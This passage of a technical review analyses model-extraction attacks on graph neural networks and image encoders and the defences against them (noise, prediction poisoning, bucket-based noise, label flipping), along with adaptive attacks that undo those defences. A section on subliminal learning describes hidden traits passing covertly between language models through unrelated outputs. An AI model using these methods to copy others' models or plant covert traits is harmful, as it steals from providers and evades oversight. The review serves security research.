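Some of the alterations are simple. Podhajski and colleagues mask features with a probability of 50%, drop links with a probability of 10%, and perturb other links. They also make a spectral alteration, which treats patterns on a graph somewhat like sounds of different pitch. For two linked nodes, the pattern (1, 1), in which both have the same value, has a frequency of 0. The pattern (1, −1), in which they have opposite values, has a frequency of 2. In general, the frequencies are the eigenvalues of

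$$I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where *A* is the table of links and *D* holds each node's number of links. The altered graph has to differ from the original more at frequencies above 1 than at frequencies below 1. Where linked nodes usually belong to the same class, the class is a low-frequency pattern, so an alteration of this kind should leave it mostly intact.

The next table compares the two attacks on separate data, averaged over the six data sets and all nine pairs of target and surrogate designs, with the links known:

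| Response | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, contrastive attack | Fidelity, original attack | Fidelity, contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 84.3% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 87.6% |
| Posteriors | 84.1% | 86.4% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| Projections | 75.6% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 81.8% |

Accuracy rose for every response, most for projections. With the help of the ground-truth labels, surrogates trained on embeddings or posteriors were now about as accurate as their targets. Podhajski and colleagues report results only for the new loss and the altered graphs together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

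They also describe their attack as superior in fidelity, but that depends on the target. Fidelity from embeddings rose from 82.9% to 86.0% for GIN targets, which their main tables cover, but fell by about three points for GAT and GraphSAGE targets. One possible reason is that the contrastive loss lets the surrogate arrange the nodes differently from the target as long as it keeps them apart. The classifier trained on correct labels may then move the surrogate towards the right answers and away from the target's mistakes.

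The contrastive attack also needed fewer queries in some cases. When a GIN target on Citeseer returned embeddings or posteriors, the contrastive attack used about 630 queries to match the best surrogate that the original attack produced with about 1,270. When the target returned projections, GAT surrogates needed similarly few queries, but GIN and GraphSAGE surrogates needed nearly 1,270.

Results were more mixed when the links were missing. For the GIN target on Amazon, a GraphSAGE surrogate trained on embeddings reached 52.5% accuracy with the original attack and 89.3% with the contrastive one. But GAT surrogates trained on projections from Coauthor did 12 to 19 points worse with the contrastive attack.

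### When projections are enough

The contrastive attack nearly closed the gap between projections and embeddings on some data sets but barely narrowed it on others. With a GIN target and a GIN surrogate on Coauthor, accuracy from projections rose from 79.0% to 92.0%, close to the 94.3% from embeddings. On Amazon, it rose only from 60.9% to 63.5%, against 91.9% from embeddings. The GIN target was the worst case on Amazon. A GIN surrogate reached 78.4% from a GAT target's projections and 82.2% from a GraphSAGE target's, both still well below the figures for embeddings.

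The following table shows how far behind embeddings the projections were, in percentage points of accuracy. It uses separate data, known links and averages over all nine pairs of designs:

| Data set | Classes | Gap, original attack | Gap, contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| DBLP | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Coauthor | 5 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
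| Amazon | 8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |

The gap generally grows with the number of classes. This may be a coincidence, since there are only six data sets and neither group tested the idea. A plausible explanation is that a projection always has two coordinates, while a posterior gains a probability with every extra class. Eight classes therefore leave more clumps next to one another on the plane than three do, and t-SNE has more chances to split a class or merge two. A surrogate that predicts a node's position slightly wrongly is then more likely to put it in the wrong clump.

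Graph density seems a less likely cause, because ACM and Amazon are the two densest graphs in the set and have very different gaps. A better test would be to merge some of Amazon's classes and see whether the gap shrinks.

Shen and colleagues expected embeddings to be the easiest response to exploit, followed by class probabilities and then projections. The results of their attack and its successor support only ranking projections last. Embeddings had no consistent advantage over class probabilities, and projections were one to twenty points behind embeddings, depending on the data set. On Coauthor, the gap shrank by more than half with the successor attack, so part of the original gap came from how the adversary used the projections rather than from what they contained.

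These results come from a narrow range of models and graphs. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) notes that earlier work covered only small GNNs. In the graphs used, linked nodes also tended to share a class. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that models were systematically harder to steal when linked nodes tended to belong to different classes. They ran twelve attacks on ten graphs with separate training, query and test nodes, and concluded that stealing a GNN is easy with a medium query budget.

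*GraphIP-Bench* tests targets that return labels or confidence scores, so it doesn't show how embeddings and projections compare. It does compare scores with labels, using queries that the adversary generated without real data. On a network of computer products, with the second-smallest of five query budgets, fidelity was 73.7% when the adversary received scores and 28.4% when it received labels. Another attack that used only labels, but trained two surrogates to agree with each other, reached 66.7%. The results varied by 14 to 21 points between runs, so the exact differences mean little, but here too the training method mattered about as much as the type of response.

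An adversary may not need the target's embeddings. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), a surrogate that used an untrained, random encoder and 100 labels from the target was slightly more accurate than both embedding-based attacks on all five data sets when those attacks were also limited to 100 queries.

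## How much of the copy comes from the response

A surrogate's accuracy may not come from the target's responses. In the GNN experiments, the adversary also had nodes from the target's data set, the correct labels for those nodes and a network design suited to graphs. The surrogate might have been nearly as accurate with much less informative responses, or with none.

### Labels the adversary already had

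Shen and colleagues train the surrogate's encoder on the target's responses but train its classifier on ground-truth labels. They cite Knockoff Nets to support their assumption that the adversary has these labels, but the adversary in that attack didn't know what the target's classes meant.

The adversary had labels for 30% of the nodes, while the target's owner trained on 20%. The adversary could have trained a classifier on those labels alone, and it should be about as accurate as the target or slightly better. In the rerun with separate test data, the original attack's surrogates were on average less accurate than the targets, whichever response they were trained on, so the adversary would probably have had a more accurate model without using the responses.

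Fidelity is harder to achieve without the target, but two independent classifiers as accurate as the average target (85.9%) would still agree on at least 71.8% of the nodes. The surrogates reached 88.7% fidelity from embeddings and 79.1% from projections. To know how much of that came from the responses, we would need the fidelity of a classifier trained on the same labels but without the responses.

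Shen and colleagues make one such comparison, with an earlier attack that never queries the target. On Pubmed, the earlier attack's surrogate reached 79.9% accuracy and 81.8% fidelity, while their own surrogates, trained on posteriors, reached about 87% accuracy and 90% to 92% fidelity. The attacks differ in more than the response, though, because the earlier one targeted a transductive model and used more training data. The earlier surrogate's fidelity was higher than its accuracy, so it repeated some of the target's mistakes even though it was trained without the target's responses.

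### Classifying through two numbers

The attack also makes the encoder's output only as long as the response. A t-SNE projection has two coordinates, so the classifier has to separate up to eight classes using two numbers.

Suppose a plot puts foxes around (−10, 0), cats around (0, 0) and dogs around (10, 0). The surrogate can tell that a photograph isn't a cat, but thinks a fox and a dog equally likely. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between the two clumps, at (0, 0), so the classifier answers "cat". (With the unsquared distance in Shen and colleagues' formula, every point between the two clumps is equally good, including the one among the cats.)

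A three-class posterior also contains only two free numbers, but it doesn't have this problem. The midpoint between a posterior that is certain of fox and one that is certain of dog is 0.5 for fox, 0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, which still rules out cat. This may be one reason posteriors produced better surrogates than projections on Pubmed, which has three classes.

An adversary could avoid the bottleneck by giving the encoder a wide output and adding a small layer that converts it to two coordinates. After training on the plot, they would discard the extra layer, as SimCLR does with its projection head, and train the classifier on the wide output. Projections may therefore do worse partly because of how the attack is designed. However, the wide output could also hold information about the classes that came from the nodes' features, not the plot, so higher accuracy wouldn't prove that the adversary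 had learned more from the plot.

### An encoder that nobody trained

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski and colleagues use a random encoder, a five-layer GCN whose weights never change, so the target has no influence on it. The adversary trains only a small classifier on the encoder's outputs, using the 100 labels that the target returns.

They compared it with Shen and colleagues' attack, which received embeddings for 100 nodes and used the same surrogate design. The target was a GraphSAGE model. CS and Physics are networks of researchers, Photo contains Amazon products, Reddit contains posts and WikiCS contains Wikipedia articles. The table shows accuracy:

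| Data set | Target | Embeddings, random queries | Untrained encoder, random queries | Untrained encoder, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 77.2% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| CS | 93.9% | 77.7% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 90.6% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 64.9% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

With random queries, the untrained encoder was only 1.9 points behind on average. On Reddit, the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Training the whole surrogate, including the encoder, on the 100 labels did much worse on Reddit (47.0%), probably because 100 labels are too few for such a large network.

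For the last column, the adversary ran the untrained encoder on all their nodes, grouped the outputs into 100 clusters and queried the node nearest the centre of each. This covers the data more evenly than random choice. Some other selection methods did worse than random queries. For example, choosing the nodes whose labels were most uncertain gave 56.4% on Physics.

The untrained encoder's lead on all five data sets depends on these chosen queries, while the embedding attack had to use random ones. Podhajski and colleagues don't report how well the embedding attack would do with chosen queries, so only the two columns with random queries give a fair comparison of the responses.

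The surrogate's design could matter more than either. On Photo, Shen and colleagues' attack reached 68.1% with its original GraphSAGE surrogate and 84.4% with the five-layer GCN, without getting anything more from the target.

WikiCS is an exception to the pattern when the measure is fidelity. Surrogates trained on embeddings agreed with the target on 81.0% of the nodes, compared with 73.6% for the untrained encoder with chosen queries and 71.4% with random ones. The target is wrong on more than a quarter of WikiCS nodes but only 4% of Physics nodes, so a surrogate has many more mistakes to copy on WikiCS. Embeddings may therefore reveal something about the target's mistakes that 100 labels don't. But the later contrastive attack also used embeddings and reached only 70.0% fidelity, so the adversary's training method matters too.

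### Why random weights are enough

Even an untrained GNN averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. When neighbours usually belong to the same class, this reduces noise without any training. Suppose a feature is 1 on average in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. Guessing a node's class from the sign of its own value would be right 69% of the time. If the node has eight neighbours of the same class and their noise is independent, the average of all nine values has a standard deviation of 0.67, and its sign gives the right class 93% of the time.

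The random weights then do little damage, because multiplying vectors by a random matrix with hundreds of outputs roughly preserves the distances between them, apart from an overall scale. Nodes with similar surroundings therefore still get similar vectors. Podhajski and colleagues also relate this to the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which compares graphs by repeatedly replacing each node's code with a new one based on its own code and its neighbours' codes. This distinguishes nodes by their surroundings without any learning. In a separate test on Physics, removing all the links lowered the surrogate's accuracy from about 90% to 77.3%.

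Random encoders do less well on the standard transductive data sets. Podhajski and colleagues collected results from earlier work that trained a classifier on a random GCN encoder and on one trained without labels (self-supervised learning). On seven data sets that they class as inductive, training the encoder added between 0.7 and 3.8 points. On the three transductive ones it added much more:

| Data set | Random encoder | Self-supervised encoder |
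|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Citeseer | 61.9% | 71.8% |
| Pubmed | 69.6% | 76.8% |

They attribute this to the encoder having more to learn from in the transductive setting, where it can train on the entire graph, including the links of the test nodes. The data sets differ in other ways too. The three transductive ones are small citation networks whose standard split provides only 20 labelled nodes per class, and a good encoder helps more when labels are scarce.

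The adversary still doesn't need the target to train such an encoder. Using self-supervised learning on their own copy of the graph and ten chosen labels from the target, they trained GIN surrogates that reached accuracies of 57.7% on Cora (the target reached 83.3%), 65.6% on Citeseer (72.1%) and 69.9% on Pubmed (80.0%).

### The target as a labelling service

Images and text raise the same question. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, gave adversaries different shares of the inputs on which the target had been trained, but not the labels. One target classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The other was a BERT model for MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The adversary could query the target only with these inputs:

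| Task | Target | Copy from 10% of the inputs | Copy from 50% of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| MNLI | 83.64% | 77.85% | 81.94% |

Shafran and colleagues then trained surrogates on the same inputs, using the target's posteriors, its hard labels or the true labels. The surrogates reached nearly identical results and learned at about the same speed. The researchers conclude that an adversary with suitable data uses the target only as a "labeling oracle". Queries from other sources, such as unrelated pictures, helped adversaries who had little suitable data, but added at most 1.4% to the surrogate's performance when the adversary had half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures.

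If the target supplies only labels, the adversary could buy them elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues estimate that commercial services would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for $2,000 to $2,400. An adversary who queries the target with 3,000 suitable pictures saves money as long as each answer costs less than 80 cents. One who has no pictures and generates 20 million artificial queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012. At Google's minimum price in 2016, those queries would have cost $10,000.

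The choice of inputs probably contributed to the close match between the three kinds of label. A large network usually classifies its own training pictures almost perfectly and with high confidence, so its labels for them are nearly the same as the true labels and its posteriors add very little. But Shafran and colleagues found some advantage for posteriors when the adversary had little of the training data and used very different queries. This agrees with the earlier CIFAR-10 results, where losing the probabilities most harmed an attack with synthetic queries.

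Their argument also covers only accuracy and explicitly excludes fidelity. For reconnaissance, another source of labels can't replace the target, because correct labels don't show which inputs the target gets wrong. But the adversary can learn about those mistakes only from queries that relate to them, and the CIFAR-10 target misclassifies only about one test picture in 22.

### Copying from unrelated responses

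In subliminal learning, the adversary's data and labels can't explain the copy, because the surrogate sees no labels and no relevant inputs. Cloud and colleagues, who described it in 2025, demonstrated it with a digit classifier. In this literature the target is the "teacher" and the surrogate the "student". The experiment works as follows:

1. The experimenter creates a network with 13 outputs: one for each digit and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network gets the same random starting weights.
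2. The first network, the target, learns to classify handwritten digits using only its ten digit outputs.
3. The second network, the surrogate, receives images of random noise and learns to match the target's three auxiliary outputs.
4. The experimenter tests the surrogate on real digits, using its ten digit outputs, which received no training signal.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times. The surrogates averaged 55.3% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%, and individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and got 75.2% accuracy when the two networks shared their starting weights and 9.5% when they did not.

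The transfer is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. When the target learns digits, its hidden layers change, and so do its auxiliary outputs. Write δ for the difference between the target's trained weights and the shared starting weights, and *J* for the matrix that describes how the responses change when the starting weights change slightly. If δ is small, the target's responses differ from the surrogate's by about *J*δ. One training step of size η on half the squared error changes the surrogate's weights by

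$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the target's weights, whatever the queries are. According to *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), Cloud and colleagues' theorem requires a shared initialisation and a sufficiently small step. If the surrogate starts from different weights, its *J* differs from the target's, and the product can be negative.

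The theorem covers only one training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the surrogate's training steps also reduced its error on digits about 78% of the time, though the steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce that error fastest, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that reduced digit error, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the surrogate matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the responses equally well whether or not it has learned to classify digits.

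Chauhan and Shah changed the target's learning rate to vary how far it moved from its starting weights. At the highest rate that still gave a good classifier, the target was 94.8% accurate and its auxiliary outputs contained 1.79 bits of information about the digit, almost as much as the 1.84 bits at the normal rate. But the surrogate could no longer use that information, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 10.4%. An adversary with labelled digits could still have trained a classifier on those three outputs, much as the GNN adversary does with embeddings.

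Accuracy also depended on the length of the response. In Li and colleagues' tests, it rose steeply as the number of auxiliary outputs increased from one, then levelled off between five and ten.

Later work disputes how much the two models must share. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in the digit experiment don't need closely matched starting weights if their output layers are compatible. The effect can also pass between separately trained language models, but it is often weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small language models a preference for an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained other models on those lists. When both models were copies of the same model, 97% of the trained models chose the animal with a higher probability than any control did. When the two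 had different starting weights and had gone through their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the typical increase among those was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for the copies.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models when the responses were full next-token probabilities. However, those responses were partly related to the preference because they included the probabilities of animal names. Removing the names sharply reduced the transfer.

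An adversary will rarely know the random weights a target model started from. But many providers adapt a public model, as Cohere may have done with BERT for its text encoder. An adversary who starts from the same public model has roughly the shared starting point that the theorem requires, and could learn more from a response than its content suggests.

### The missing control

Experiments on subliminal learning usually include a control model trained on responses from a model without the trait being studied. The GNN attacks have no such comparison. Li and colleagues trained one language model on number lists from a model with a hidden preference for cats, and another on lists from a model without the preference. The first named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, and the second did so in 2.9%. Since everything else was the same, the difference must have come from the responses.

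A similar test for GNNs would keep the query nodes, the ground-truth labels and the surrogate's design, and replace only the response:

| Replacement | What the surrogate's score would measure |
|---|---|
| None, with an untrained encoder | How far the labels, features and links go by themselves |
| None, with the whole surrogate trained on the labels | How well the adversary could do without the target |
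| Random numbers for each node | The effect of training the encoder on a meaningless response |
| A t-SNE plot of an untrained encoder | How much a plot owes to the query graph alone |
| Responses from another model trained for the same task | How much fidelity would arise from any competent model |

Neither Shen and colleagues' paper nor the contrastive attack paper reports these controls at the full query budget. The untrained encoder in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* is the closest to such a control, but its classifier was trained on the target's labels instead of the ground truth.

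The control with an untrained encoder's plot matters most for projections. When Podhajski and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of the Physics network, an untrained encoder separated the classes into clear clusters, much as a trained one did. An adversary could draw such a plot without contacting the target. If surrogates trained on that plot were as accurate and faithful as those trained on the target's plot, the target's plot would have contributed almost nothing to the copy.

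The test would need more than the usual five runs. If results varied as much as they did for projections on Pubmed (a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points), five runs for each plot would leave a standard error of about 2.9 points in the difference between the two averages. A real difference of four or five points could easily go unnoticed. Fifty runs for each plot would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points. Reporting fidelity separately for the nodes the target misclassifies would also help, because a surrogate can't agree with the target there simply by classifying them correctly.

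## Changing the response to make copying harder

A provider can withhold part of a response, for example by returning only labels or rounded numbers, or alter it so that anyone who trains on it learns something wrong. Altering the response can remove only what the surrogate gains from it, so the adversary keeps whatever it already had. Honest users receive the same altered response, so this defence is useful only if it harms the adversary more than it harms them.

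### Why random noise averages out

The simplest alteration is random noise. Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of a fox the value 5 in one coordinate of its embedding, and the provider adds or subtracts 2 at random:

| Queries | Noise | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photograph four times | New for each query | 7, 3, 3, 7 | 5 |
| The same photograph four times | Fixed for each input | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
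| Four similar photographs (5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.2 before noise) | Fixed for each input | 7.1, 2.9, 3.0, 7.2 | 5.05 |

In the first case, the adversary recovers the true value by repeating the query. The provider can prevent this by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that a photograph always gets the same noise. But similar photographs still get unrelated noise, which cancels again in the last row. The noise cancels exactly here only because the signs happen to balance. In general, the typical error in the average of *n* responses is 2/√*n*, or 0.2 for 100 responses.

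The adversary doesn't have to calculate these averages, because training has the same effect. If *t* is the true response, *s* is the surrogate's output and ε is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s - t - \varepsilon)^2\right] = (s-t)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The noise adds the same amount to the surrogate's expected loss whatever the surrogate outputs, so the best output is still *t*, the original model's output before noise was added. The surrogate learns *t* only if it has to fit many similar inputs at once. A large network trained on few queries can memorise the noise.

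How much of the noise averages out depends on how the adversary learns. *Model Privacy* (2025), which analyses the trade-off between protection and usefulness, considers four kinds of learner, including *k*-nearest neighbours. This learner can answer a query with the average response to the *k* most similar queries. With *k* = 1, the copy reproduces the noise in full, while with *k* = 25, the typical error from noise is a fifth as large.

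A provider could add similar noise to the responses for similar inputs, so that averaging those responses wouldn't remove it. But the altered responses would then vary smoothly with the input, and a surrogate could learn to reproduce them. If they are still useful to honest users, the surrogate is probably useful to the adversary too.

### Posteriors that keep the top class

A provider can change the probabilities in a posterior without changing the label. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a defence that changes them as much as possible while keeping the most likely class the same. The earlier photograph had probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. Measured by straight-line distance, the furthest permitted response is just over 0.5 for cat, just under 0.5 for fox and 0 for dog, so a surrogate trained on it would learn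 to rate fox almost as likely as cat for this photograph.

Honest users who read only the label lose nothing, but those who send uncertain cases to a human expert would be misled about which cases are uncertain.

Prediction poisoning, which the group behind Knockoff Nets proposed in 2020, chooses the change that most misdirects the surrogate's training. As explained earlier, each training step pushes the surrogate's logits in the direction *p* − *q*, where *p* is the response and *q* is the surrogate's current posterior. Suppose *q* is 0.57 for cat, 0.29 for dog and 0.14 for fox:

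| Response | Cat | Dog | Fox | Push on the surrogate's logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.10, −0.05, −0.05) |
| Poisoned | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 | (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) |

The poisoned response has the same label but reverses the step exactly. However, the provider doesn't know *q*, so it has to train its own surrogate and hope that the adversary's behaves similarly. The reversal also applies only at this point in training. A surrogate that trains on the poisoned response for long enough will approach its probabilities of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19, and still predict "cat".

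An adaptive adversary first tries to recover the original probabilities. If a provider always swapped the second and third probabilities, an adversary who discovered the rule could swap them back. If the provider instead returned 0.6 for every top probability between 0.5 and 0.7, the adversary could not recover the exact value, because 0.52 and 0.67 would give the same response. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats the defence as a contest between a provider who alters the probabilities and an adversary who tries to reverse the alteration. It uses information theory to choose alterations that resist recovery, within a limit on the harm to honest users. Tang and colleagues report that this protects significantly better against adaptive attacks than earlier perturbations, with less loss of usefulness.

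A provider can also build the defence into the model. One approach trains an ensemble of different networks to be accurate on ordinary inputs but hard to imitate on the kinds of inputs an adversary might send. The provider returns the ensemble's combined answer, so it doesn't need a separate step to alter the response.

If a defence preserves the top class, an adversary can discard the probabilities and train on the labels. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, copies trained this way scored under four percentage points lower with existing pictures and 13 points lower with synthetic ones. For those attacks, an adversary who ignored the probabilities could therefore lose no more than that to such a defence, however it altered them.

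### Noise on embeddings

Embeddings have no top class to preserve. Dziedzic and colleagues added Gaussian noise to them and summarise the result as a loss of up to 10% for a non-adaptive adversary and 1% to 2% for honest users. Their detailed results show that the noise had an average of 10 in the test where the adversary lost that much. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 9,000 queries, with the adversary using squared error:

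| Standard deviation | Honest user, average 10 | Adversary, average 10 | Honest user, average 0 | Adversary, average 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 56.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 63.4% |

With an average of zero, the noise hurt the adversary no more than it hurt honest users. Almost all the extra damage in the other test came from adding 10 to every coordinate, and increasing the randomness made little further difference. An honest user's head can absorb a constant shift *c* by changing its bias:

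$$w\cdot(h+c)+b = w\cdot h + (b + w\cdot c).$$

An adversary can undo the shift just as easily by subtracting the average response from every response. The 10-point loss therefore applies only to an adversary who doesn't look at the data.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tried replacing an embedding with large noise whenever it was very similar to one they had already returned. This blocks the averaging over similar inputs described above. In one test, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 41.2% for an adversary who sent two versions of every picture, but only from 66.9% to 65.4% for an honest user. An adversary who queries each picture once and reuses the response, as in *StolenEncoder*, would mostly avoid the noise. If an adversary spread the versions over several accounts, the provider would have to compare queries across accounts.

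Prediction poisoning is also harder with embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that the provider would have to misdirect the training of a surrogate encoder without disrupting the head an honest user trains on the embeddings. That requires guessing the honest user's task and labels as well as the adversary's loss function.

### Charging for coverage

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* proposes a defence that treats users differently. It relies on the difference, noted earlier, in how much of the embedding space thieves and ordinary customers cover. The defence works as follows:

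1. The provider assigns each embedding it returns to one of 4,096 buckets, using random projections that tend to put similar embeddings in the same bucket.
2. It keeps track of the share of buckets that each account has reached.
3. It adds noise that grows exponentially with that share.
4. It applies a different secret transformation to each account's embeddings, such as an affine map (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) or a reordering of the coordinates.

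If *E* is the share of buckets reached, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = \lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{E/\beta} - 1\right]$$

with λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8 in the main experiments. An account that has reached 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002, one at 60% gets 0.03, and one at 80% gets 1. The ordinary tasks in the tests stayed below 30% after 50,000 queries, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet pictures reached 80%.

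The fourth step is meant to stop an adversary from spreading queries over several accounts. It transforms each account's embeddings differently, so embeddings from two accounts no longer share a coordinate system. An honest user can still train a head on the transformed embeddings almost as well as on the originals. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the target is an ImageNet encoder. LAION is a large collection of images from the web.

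| User | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Adversary, 50,000 ImageNet pictures | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Adversary, 100,000 ImageNet pictures | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Adversary, 100,000 LAION pictures | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Adversary, two accounts with 50,000 ImageNet pictures each | | 39.6% |
| Adversary, six accounts with about 16,700 each | | 26.6% |

This gives a much better trade-off than constant noise. In the same set-up, constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered performance by less than 1% for both legitimate users and the adversary, while a standard deviation of 10 lowered it for both by between 15% and more than 40%.

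The tests favour the defence. The adversary with 100,000 queries did worse than the one with 50,000 because the later responses were noisy. An adversary who noticed this could use only the early responses. To combine two accounts, the adversary used 10,000 shared queries to learn a linear map between them, although far fewer might be enough. If there is no noise, 2,049 suitable queries are enough in principle to learn an affine transformation of embeddings with 2,048 numbers, and the early responses contain almost no noise.

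The honest users in the tests also had narrow tasks, such as classifying house numbers. A company that indexes all kinds of photographs for a search engine would cover much of the embedding space and could receive the same noise as an adversary. The affine maps could also spoil its similarity searches, which depend on the angles between embeddings. An adversary who wants the encoder for only one narrow task would look like an honest user.

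### Removing the noise

*BESA* lets an adaptive adversary identify an alteration and then try to reverse it. Ren and colleagues tested it on embeddings that the provider had rounded, reduced to their largest values or altered with Gaussian noise. When the provider added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 encoder, *BESA* raised the accuracy of surrogates made with the *StolenEncoder* attack from 62.3% to 78.6%. The largest gain came on handwritten digits when the provider combined rounding with noise.

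The attack also worked, though less well, on an alteration that the recovery network was not trained on. Ren and colleagues trained the network on the other two alterations and tested it on noise, where it raised the accuracy of the same kind of surrogate from 60.7% to 71.2%.

A network can remove some noise from a single response because real embeddings don't fill their space. Suppose embeddings have 2,048 coordinates but vary in only 50 directions. Noise added independently to each coordinate spreads over all 2,048 dimensions, so an adversary who knows the 50 directions can discard about 98% of the noise's variance. With more coordinates, the provider can add noise in more places, but the adversary can more easily distinguish it from the embedding.

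Ren and colleagues did not test *BESA* against the bucket defence, whose noise changes as an account's coverage grows.

### Noise on projections

Shen and colleagues tested whether adding Gaussian noise to t-SNE coordinates and embeddings would hinder their attack on graph neural networks, using the ACM data set. The surrog，models' accuracy hardly changed when they added noise to the embeddings, and it began to fall with noisy t-SNE coordinates only when the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 7. They concluded that their preliminary experiment gave no concrete evidence that random noise would stop the attack.

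The noise's standard deviation of 7 is hard to interpret without the spread of the coordinates, which is not reported alongside it. If the centres of two clumps are a distance *D* apart, noise with standard deviation σ moves a point from one centre to a position nearer the other with probability Φ(−*D*/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 7, that probability is about 0.02% for clumps 50 units apart and 24% for clumps 10 units apart.

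Even in the second plot, an adversary could find the clumps. If each contains 300 points, the noise typically moves a clump's average position by only 7/√300, or about 0.4 units, along each axis. The surrogate learns to predict positions from the nodes' features and links, so noise unrelated to these tends to average out during training. The surrogate's outputs for new nodes contain no added noise.

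Embeddings have a further advantage against noise because they can separate the classes along many coordinates at once. If the centres of two classes differ by 2 in one coordinate, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 7 puts 44% of points closer to the wrong centre. If the centres differ by 2 in each of 256 coordinates, they are 32 units apart, and the same noise in every coordinate puts only about 1% of points closer to the wrong centre.

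The embedding results may also have hardly changed because the surrogate barely needed the embeddings. As the noise grows, the response approaches random numbers for each node, which is one of the missing controls discussed in the previous section. If accuracy stays high even then, that would support this explanation.

Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much the noise harms honest users, and the harm is likely to be large for a plot. A person looks at each point once and can't average out the noise as a surrogate model does. If the noise moved a quarter of the points towards the wrong cluster, the plot would be nearly useless to that person, but the adversary could still learn from it.

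### Flipping labels

When the response is a single label, the only way to alter it is to return a wrong answer. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski and colleagues changed 10% of the target's labels at random and repeated their attack with an untrained encoder and 100 chosen queries. The last column shows nine-tenths of the target's original accuracy, which is roughly what an honest user would get from the defended service:

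| Data set | Surrogate, true responses | Surrogate, 10% flipped | Defended service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 91.2% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Photo | 86.8% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Reddit | 82.5% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| CS | 78.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| WikiCS | 65.5% | 62.7% | 65.3% |

The adversary lost 0.5 to 4.3 points, while honest users would lose 7 to 10. On Physics, the copy would be more accurate than the service it copied.

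Fidelity fell further on four of the five data sets, by about 8 to 12 points. If the test compared the surrogate with the flipped labels, the flipping itself would account for most of that drop, because even a perfect copy of the original model would agree with those labels on only 90% of the nodes.

Wrong labels average out across similar nodes when most of the labels are correct. If there are two classes, nine similar nodes belong to the same one, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times. With fewer labels, errors are less likely to average out. In a separate test with ten queries on Pubmed, flipping labels lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 67.0% to 57.2%. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were only three runs and the results varied by six to seven points between them.

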